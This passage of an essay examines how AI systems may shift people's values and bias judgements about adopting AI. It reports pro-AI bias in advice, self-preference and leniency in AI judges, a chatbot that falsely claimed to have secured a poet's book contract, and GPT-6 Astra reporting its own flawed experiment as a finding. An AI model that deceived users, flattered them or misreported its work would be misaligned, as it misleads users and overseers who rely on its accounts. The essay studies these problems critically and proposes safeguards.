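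Training on approval could therefore encourage such responses, but the ratings don't show that it has changed anyone's values. Some users may simply like handing decisions over. Others sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given before the regret would have counted in the system's favour.

An assistant that keeps up with people's changing values also has to tell a change of mind from a passing inconsistency. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. When the same pair came up again, people changed their answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to have simplified how they decided, perhaps by ignoring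 a patient's drinking or number of children. Others varied in ways that could reflect tiredness or inattention.

Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow the earlier answer, the later one or neither, and conclude that it depends on why the person changed. That reason is seldom clear from the person's choices. An assistant that treated every new answer as a new value would act on answers people gave when they weren't paying attention, but averaging all their answers would make it slow to adjust when they had really reconsidered.

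### Limits on how an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect Carroll and colleagues' cautious rule to recommend doing nothing in most real situations. They think AI systems will inevitably influence people's preferences, so designers should set limits on how. A system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- *Inner coherence.* It should not set people's immediate wants and goals against their deeper commitments, for instance by helping someone earn more for their family at the cost of any time with them.
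- *Reflective endorsement.* People should not be dissatisfied afterwards with how things went.
- *Bounded influence.* It should not move people's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- *Epistemic integrity.* It should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape what they want.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less certain it is of what people want, the more it should keep their options open.

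The test of reflective endorsement picks a final moment and uses the values the person holds then. They fail to endorse what happened if they would prefer some readily available alternative. In the paper's terms, a system may act only if

dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by the final values ≤ a set tolerance.

Bob easily passes this test, since by the end he is a conspiracy theorist who would not want to change anything. Alice passes too. The test is therefore open to the same objection as Harman's "I'll be glad I did it". It is worse in one respect, because the young mother's gladness comes from loving her child, while here the system being tested can itself produce the gladness. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could ask for endorsement over a period instead of at one moment. That would catch someone who regrets the change for a while and then gets used to it,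 but not someone whose values change early and stay changed.

The other constraints handle Bob's case better. If the theories are false, showing them to him violates epistemic integrity, and turning him into a conspiracy theorist probably exceeds any reasonable limit on influence. A harder case is a widower who talks every evening to an AI companion that gently steers him away from thinking about his wife. It tells him nothing false, he feels less torn, and a year later he is glad of the change. Bounded influence seems most likely to rule this out.

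Kanwal and Tran define it by comparing the preferences we can expect a person to have with the system to those we can expect under some baseline, such as life without it. The gap between the two must never exceed a fixed limit, and its total over time must not exceed a fixed budget. A system can't get round this by moving people in small steps, as the town did with robot care, because the gap is measured from the baseline, not from the last step.

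A change also uses more of the budget the longer it lasts, so a gap of 0.1 that lasts a hundred weeks uses as much as a gap of 1 that lasts ten. This is a sensible way to restrain manipulation, but it would restrain a good teacher just as much. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for education the baseline could be a human tutor. The result then depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The widower's companion may have changed him a lot compared with evenings alone, but very little compared with a kind friend who also wanted to cheer him up.

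Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for people whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They do not claim that their five constraints are the only reasonable ones, and they leave open how to measure the gap and how large it may be. Designers would have to settle both questions before using the proposal, and their answers would largely determine which changes it allowed.

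### Assistants that hold people to their past

An AI can also fail people by holding them to values they would otherwise have left behind. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, in which neighbours pull on one another's values, everyone also has an assistant that keeps an estimate of their values. The assistant updates its estimate at each step:

new estimate = old estimate + *λ* × (person's values − old estimate).

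The person's values change too. Leaving out the neighbours and some random variation, the rule is

new values = old values + *α* × (assistant's estimate − old values) + *k* × (best values − old values).

Here *λ* is how fast the assistant learns, and *k* is how strongly experience pulls people towards the values that work best in their surroundings. The parameter *α*, which Tomašev and colleagues call *alignment strength*, is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its estimate of their values. That estimate comes from the person's past, so the assistant pulls them back towards who they used to be.

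The standard settings are *λ* = *α* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.05. Suppose a person and their assistant both start at 0, and the best values suddenly move to 1. After one step the person is at 0.05. At the next step, experience pulls them up by 0.0475 and the assistant, whose estimate is still 0, pulls them back by 0.005, leaving them at 0.0925. Under these rules, the person needs about 25 steps to get halfway to the new values. They would need about 14 without the assistant's pull, and about 80 with an alignment strength of 0.5.

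If the best values keep moving at a steady speed *v*, the person never catches up, and eventually trails behind by

lag = (*v* ÷ *k*) × (1 + *α* ÷ *λ*).

At a speed of 0.002 per step, the lag is 0.04 with no pull from the assistant, 0.08 at the standard settings and 0.24 with an alignment strength of 0.5. Stronger alignment always increases the lag. Faster learning reduces it, because an assistant with a more up-to-date estimate pulls the person back less. Raising the learning rate *λ* to 0.5 as well brings the lag back down to 0.08. Tomašev and colleagues compare an assistant that learns only from the past to someone who gives their past selves all the weight in Pettigrew's average.

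People in the model stop using an assistant that misunderstands them, but this does not protect them from falling behind. The chance that they use it is

exp(−5 × gap²),

where the gap is the distance between their values and the assistant's estimate. Under steady change, the gap settles at *v* ÷ *λ*, which is 0.02 here, whatever the alignment strength. People therefore use the assistant 99.8 per cent of the time, even when it has left them six times as far behind as they would have been without its pull. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. The assistant seems to understand its user very well because both are out of date in the same way. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape, since it hides whatever gap there is.

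The simulations show the same pattern. In one, the best values suddenly moved by 1.5. A population with an alignment strength of 0.1 recovered quickly, but one with a strength of 0.5 was still far behind and still using its assistants heavily when the simulation ended 120 steps later. In other runs, recovery times rose sharply when alignment strength was above 0.25 and the assistants' learning rate was below 0.1.

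Tomašev and colleagues describe this as value lock-in, but it is milder than what MacAskill fears. In the worked example, the person does eventually reach the new values after a single change, because the assistant's estimate catches up and its pull disappears. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models permanent lock-in. People and an AI learn from each other's beliefs without realising that they are counting the same evidence twice, and if they trust each other enough, they become certain of something false. But that model is about beliefs, not values, and it leaves open how far other forces would pull people back towards the truth.

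The delay matters more if institutions follow public opinion. In an extension of the model by Tomašev and colleagues, assistants slow the change in people's values. Institutions then change more slowly too, which puts less pressure on people to change. If institutions respond to opinion at a rate of 0.05, society changes at half the speed it otherwise would, even when the assistants exert no pull. With an alignment strength of 0.1, it changes at a third of that speed, and with 0.5, at a seventh.

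### Who decides which values are best

All these results assume that a person's surroundings determine which values are best for them. People in the model do better the more their values fit their surroundings, so it counts as success when someone adapts like Elster's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose employers stop giving time off to mourn, so that life becomes easier for people who grieve less. By the model's standard, people who still value grief would be badly adapted, and an assistant that helped them keep that value would be harmful.

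Tomašev and colleagues say that their model cannot distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones. If a society were losing its respect for human rights, assistants that held people to their earlier values might protect those rights. The model therefore gives good reason to think that strong alignment to past values would slow change, but not that slower change would be worse.

Other assumptions also limit how well the model applies to real societies. It has no births or deaths, so it leaves out how the result of a vote can change as the electorate changes, even if no individual voter's values do. Its assistants only pull people towards their past values, whereas Bob's system pulls him towards whatever earns the most reward. Tomašev and colleagues also chose the alignment strengths instead of estimating them from real users, so the numbers illustrate how the pulls interact but do not predict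 how long anyone's values will lag.

Their suggested remedy relies on the same assumption about best values. An assistant would reduce its influence on its user when the user fell behind the best values, and restore it when the user caught up. This works well in the simulations, especially if the assistant also learns faster during the change. But a real assistant would need to know which values were best, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that it would have to rely on a substitute measure. If that measure were how well people got on with those around them, an assistant would reduce its influence on a mourner whose neighbours had all stopped mourning, whether or not the neighbours were right.

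## AI as a judge of its own adoption

People and governments can ask an AI assistant whether to rely on AI assistants. Suppose a country has had AI tutors in its schools for five years and has to decide whether to keep them. Officials ask a chatbot to summarise the research. Another AI system marks the exams that show how much pupils have learned, and many parents use AI to draft their letters to the ministry. The ministry concludes that the tutors are a success. It may well be right, but it has relied on AI at nearly every step.

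The argument for worrying about this has two premises:

1. A fair judgement of a technology needs standards and evidence that the technology does not control.
2. Advanced AI can influence both the standards by which people judge it and the evidence they use.

If both are true, people's approval of AI is weaker evidence that adopting it was right when AI helped them reach that judgment.

### How much independence a judge needs

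The first premise is too strong if "control" means any influence at all. Schools shape how people judge schools, but few people think that only the unschooled can judge them fairly. People can also correct for an influence they understand, as they would with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The serious problem is an influence of unknown size that would lead people to approve of the technology even if it were bad.

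Suppose the ministry thinks the tutors are equally likely to do good or harm. An independent review would approve good tutors with probability 0.9 and harmful ones with probability 0.3, so its approval raises the probability that the tutors do good from 0.5 to 0.75. A review that relies on AI and is biased in AI's favour might approve good tutors with probability 0.98 and harmful ones with probability 0.6, so its approval raises the probability only to about 0.62.

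But a rejection from the second review is stronger evidence than one from the first, independent review. It lowers the probability to about 0.05, rather than about 0.13. People similarly give more weight to a report that smoking is harmful when it comes from a tobacco company's scientist. The argument therefore applies to approval, and only if AI's influence tends to favour AI. If AI's influence tended to count against AI, approval given with its help would be especially good evidence.

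*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) supports the second premise's claim about standards. AI systems that respond to what people want can also persuade them and rearrange their options, so people's choices are not always independent evidence of what is good for them.

### Print and television

People also used earlier technologies to debate those technologies. In 1492 the German abbot Johannes Trithemius wrote *In Praise of Scribes*, which urged monks to keep copying books by hand, and he had it printed two years later. In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), the critic Neil Postman argued that television had made people expect public debate to be entertaining, which is a claim about people's standards as well as their evidence. He made his case in a book, where he could expect more patience than a television audience would have given him.

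Newspaper owners and broadcasters could decide which arguments reached the public, but people still wrote the arguments. An AI system can summarise a book, answer readers' questions about it and write replies to it, none of which the press that printed Trithemius's book could do. Even a handwritten pamphlet attacking AI may reach most of its readers through an AI summary.

The difference is partly one of degree, since editors have always cut and summarised. But parents, officials and examiners who read different newspapers would tend to make different mistakes, which might partly cancel out. If they all use the same few AI models, they may all make the same mistake.

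### Arguing for AI

AI systems can already out-argue expert debaters by text when researchers instruct them to persuade. They could use the same ability to defend AI without wanting it to be adopted, if a company told them to or if they had learned a favourable view of it in training. A 2025 study by Bojic and colleagues, cited in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026), found that language models express more positive attitudes towards artificial general intelligence than people do.

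People may also find AI convincing without acting on what it says. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with an AI chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. They rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic. The AI advisers shared more facts and gave reasons for their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the groups.

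This is reassuring about how much AI advice changes what people do, but less so about how they would judge that advice. A government that surveyed these participants would find that they rated AI advisers above human ones, although neither had made a detectable difference to their decisions.

### Advising people and officials

Trabelsi and colleagues tested whether AI models favour AI when they give advice. They asked 11 models for five ranked suggestions on what to study, which career to follow, what to invest in or what business to start. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about studying or starting a business, but in only 41 per cent of those about investment.

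These figures alone do not show a bias, because AI may be a good thing to study and nobody knows how often a perfect adviser would suggest it. The researchers therefore also compared the models' salary estimates with official American records. On average, the models overestimated salaries by 11.0 per cent for AI jobs and by 3.5 per cent for closely matched jobs outside AI.

They then changed only the job title in 495 pairs of matched jobs. The AI-related title raised the models' pay estimates by 10.2 per cent, but the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid 2.7 per cent more. The models therefore overestimated the relative pay of AI jobs by about 7 per cent (1.102 ÷ 1.027 ≈ 1.07). In another test, the models overestimated how many degrees and other qualifications AI programmes awarded, by about 28 per cent more than for similar computing programmes. General enthusiasm for high technology therefore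 does not explain the pattern.

The models could not search the web, and the researchers switched off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning where possible. A chatbot that looked up real salaries might do better. Optimism about AI careers is different from optimism about AI tutors, but someone who takes the models' advice and trains for a job in AI gains a reason to hope that society adopts more AI.

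Ji argues that AI advice can make a choice look settled when it is not. A system may accurately estimate a student's chance of getting into a course or finding a job afterwards, but it cannot tell the student what it will mean to become the person who lives that life. Putting a number on the future can make a question about whom to become look like a question about odds. Ji calls the result the *illusion of opting*. The student seems to opt, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense of taking up a future as their own, but has really converted or drifted, because the system had already shaped which futures looked realistic.

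Ji's most extreme case involves a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, falsely claimed to have negotiated a contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and told him where to meet an agent to sign it. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

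Most cases would involve no lies. For example, a forecast that AI tutors will raise pupils' future earnings by 4 per cent might be correct. But a minister who adopts the tutors on that basis alone has not considered whether children should learn mainly from people, and growing up with the tutors may change how pupils answer that question.

Parents, teachers and careers advisers also frame people's choices, and Ji accepts that nobody forms an ambition without influence. But Ji thinks AI differs in how quickly it turns a vague hope into a definite plan, before the person has had time to try it out, be disappointed or talk to others. Ji expects the effect to be worst for people with few trusted advisers and little room for error, who may treat an AI recommendation as their only guide. This account is plausible, but Ji does not measure how often such harm occurs.

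Having an official make the final decision may not help much. According to research that Ji reviews, people who use such software can rely on it too heavily and judge less carefully, even when they formally remain in charge. Software also tends to replace what an institution cares about with something measurable, such as a predicted cost in place of need or a score in place of merit. An official who asks whether the tutors work may get an accurate answer about test results and not notice that it answers a different question.

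### Selecting and summarising the evidence

Language models tend to prefer text that language models wrote. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyses an experiment by Laurito and colleagues. In the experiment, five older models chose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports a similar preference for machine-written summaries, which was stronger when those summaries had less in common with the human ones.

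A preference for AI-written text could affect a public debate about AI even if the models were neutral about AI itself. Suppose the public is evenly divided over the AI tutors. Supporters write to the ministry with AI's help, while opponents, who dislike AI, write their own letters. An AI system compares 100 pairs of equally good letters, one from each side, and chooses one from each pair to pass on to officials. If it picks the AI-written letter 70 per cent of the time, officials will read 70 letters in favour and 30 against.

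Opponents could remove the bias by using AI too, as Trithemius did when he had his defence of scribes printed. But they would then have to adopt the technology to get a fair hearing for their case against it.

### Grading the results

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found that AI models also favour their own answers. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

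self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model.

Self-preference is how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If the model ranks its answer second and the others rank it fourth on average, its self-preference is 2. Because all the judges rank the same answer, writing well does not in itself raise a model's self-preference. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

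Apparent self-preference can partly be error, however, because a model that cannot solve a problem is often also bad at telling which answers to it are right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by using models of similar ability for comparison. On a set of mathematics problems, measured self-preference fell by almost 99 per cent on average. On a broad multiple-choice test, most of the 11 models still showed some self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Yang, Hu and colleagues studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) and found that greater ability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse.

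Standard tests can also make AI look readier for work than it is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A ministry that relied on such an index might hand work to AI too early.

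An AI grader can also be too generous without favouring itself. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects as well as a paid professional would. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the index's human judges with an AI judge. The researchers adjusted the AI judge until it matched human verdicts on four earlier models, then used it on two newer ones.

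| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but rated the newer ones two to three times as successful as they were. According to the Center for AI Safety, this happened because checking the work takes the same skills as doing it. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge that could not use the design software properly would miss the flaws in the 3D model.

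Such errors can also make AI look worse than it is. In an earlier round of Epoch's tests, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) summarise in *We tried to automate Epoch*, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this as an important finding about what the models could do.

In the schools example, the exam results are probably the evidence the ministry trusts most. But pupils who spend years with AI tutors may start to write more like them. If the AI examiner scores that style higher, marks will rise even if the pupils have learned nothing extra.

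### Making refusal costly

Even a fair judge may have to recommend keeping a technology that society should not have adopted. Suppose people value schools with AI tutors at 6 and schools with only human teachers at 7, and these values never change. After five years, many teachers have left, and replacing them would cost 3. Keeping the tutors is still worth 6, while going back is worth 7 − 3 = 4. A fair judge would tell the ministry to keep the tutors, but this advice wouldn't show that the country was right to adopt them. To find that out, the ministry would also have to ask whether people would choose the tutors again if going back were free.

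Use of AI is growing fast enough for this to matter. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51 per cent in April 2025 to 38 per cent that November, and daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 per cent. These figures don't measure dependence, which begins when people lose a skill or an institution stops paying for the alternative. Epoch, for example, now partly automates its basic charts, but its staff could presumably still make them without AI.

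### More use, less approval

Public opinion of AI in the United States has not warmed as use has spread, which suggests that using AI does not reliably make people approve of it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports in its headline that Americans are using AI more while their views of it grow more negative. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in four adults use chatbots every day, but that more adults expect AI to affect them badly than well. Younger adults were sceptical too.

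In a February 2026 Pew survey, 63 per cent of adults said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll that September, the figures were 64 and 8 per cent (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew let people answer "not sure", so the difference between 2 and 8 per cent does not show that more people now want AI to speed up. Labow also reports that 21 per cent of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections, and 10 per cent to decide how to vote.

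This polling is good evidence against the idea that AI has already won over the people judging it. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because people who use AI may have grown fonder of it while others turned against it. Someone can also think that AI is advancing too fast and still feel unable to do their job without it. And the polls describe people who formed most of their values before chatbots existed, which will not be true of today's schoolchildren.

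### How AI could improve the judgement

Long before AI existed, people judged technologies badly because they overlooked outcomes, listened to lobbyists and read only some of the evidence. AI might help with each of these problems. It could look for side effects nobody had thought of, show a policy's supporters the objections to it, or read all 10,000 letters to a ministry when officials have time for only 50.

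In tests by the Center for AI Safety, AI agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work. The results improved when a separate agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. A ministry could similarly have one system write the case for the tutors and another criticize it.

Forecasts have the advantage that people can check them. If an AI system predicts that reading scores will rise by 5 points in two years, the ministry can compare the prediction with the actual scores, as long as AI does not mark the tests. After checking enough forecasts, the ministry will know how far to trust the system. A forecast that people will be glad to have the tutors is less useful even when it comes true because, as Harman argued, being glad of a choice does not show that it was right.

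AI may also help groups deliberate. In an experiment that Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024, small groups of British people discussed divisive political questions using a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member wrote down an opinion, and the system drafted several group statements and chose one by predicting how each member would rank them. The members criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also gave weight to the minority's criticisms.

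This result is promising for questions where people mostly need to understand one another. But the researchers designed the system to produce statements that people would endorse, so endorsement does not show that the statements were wise. If a group were discussing whether to restrict AI, the statement everyone could accept might leave out the most important objection.

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to represent people's reasons as well as their preferences. One group may rank free speech above moderating harmful posts because free speech helps people find the truth, while another puts moderation first to protect people's dignity. This looks like a difference in taste if a system records only the rankings, but people can debate the reasons if it records those too. Edelman and colleagues think such systems could help democracies respond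 faster to new technology, and could distinguish a change of values that people would endorse on reflection from drift or manipulation.

This approach is still mostly theoretical, as its proponents acknowledge. It would be very useful for judging AI because it addresses the question that opinion polls leave open. But it would be circular in the hardest cases, since an AI system would be deciding whether AI had manipulated people. Someone would first have to check its judgments another way, perhaps on older changes of opinion whose causes historians already understand.

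### Safeguards for an independent judgement

Before a country adopts AI, it can write down what would count as failure, as it could for any trial. With AI, it also has to decide who will measure the results. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI judge was always asked whether a client would accept the work, but its answers became too generous when the models improved. If a country used AI to mark school exams, it could detect this problem by having people mark a random sample each year. If human examiners passed 60 of 100 scripts and the AI passed 75 of them, the ministry would know roughly how much the AI was inflating the national pass rate. The sample would not help if the human examiners had come to share the AI's taste in writing.

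Judges who do not use the system are harder to find each year. Those who remain may know little about it, and some avoid it because they already dislike it. Using human judges also does not fully remove the preference for machine-written text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 people tried to tell human from machine writing in nine languages. They were right 87.6 per cent of the time but did not always prefer the human text, especially when they could not tell who had written it. It may be better to have some people use the tutors for a few months and then stop for a while before judging them, so that they know the system but do not depend on it.

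Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of AI judges from different companies. This works well against self-preference. If one judge in eight ranks its own model's answer 1.22 places too high, the panel's average moves by only 1.22 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.15 places, and the other judges' biases towards their own models' answers offset even that. But a panel does nothing about a bias that all its members share. If all eight rank machine-written answers two places too high compared with human ones, the panel's average will also be two places too high.

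The bias that models share towards AI-written text may be larger than each model's bias towards its own. In the experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 percentage points more often than people did. A model's extra preference for its own text averaged about 2 points across all three kinds of description, too little to distinguish from chance. Models from different developers can also be related. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that models built on Alibaba's Qwen tended to favour one another. Rival systems are therefore much more useful for choosing between AI products than for deciding between AI and people.

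Disclosure means telling people when AI has written, selected or graded something, so they can take that into account. Ji would go further, with three requirements. *Existential honesty* would require a system to disclose what it cannot establish about a person's future and which values its advice assumes. *Ecological rationality* would require the advice to suit people's actual circumstances, including how well they could absorb a mistake. *Counterfactual reparation* would require institutions to keep records of why a system recommended a path and to help people return to alternatives they gave up. In the schools example, that might mean continuing to train teachers who can work without the tutors. This training would cost money every year and would be easy to cut once most people were content.

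Labels have no predictable effect. When Ansari and colleagues told the AI judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell by less than a tenth of a place. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that labels shifted AI judges' scores in ways that depended on the judge and the text. Claude, for instance, scored one text about chess higher when the label named a rival model, while Gemini scored a different text lower when it carried a rival's label. People may be no more consistent. A minister who reads that AI helped to prepare a report on the tutors learns that the report may be biased, but not in which direction or by how much. To find out, the ministry would need a second report from people who worked without AI.
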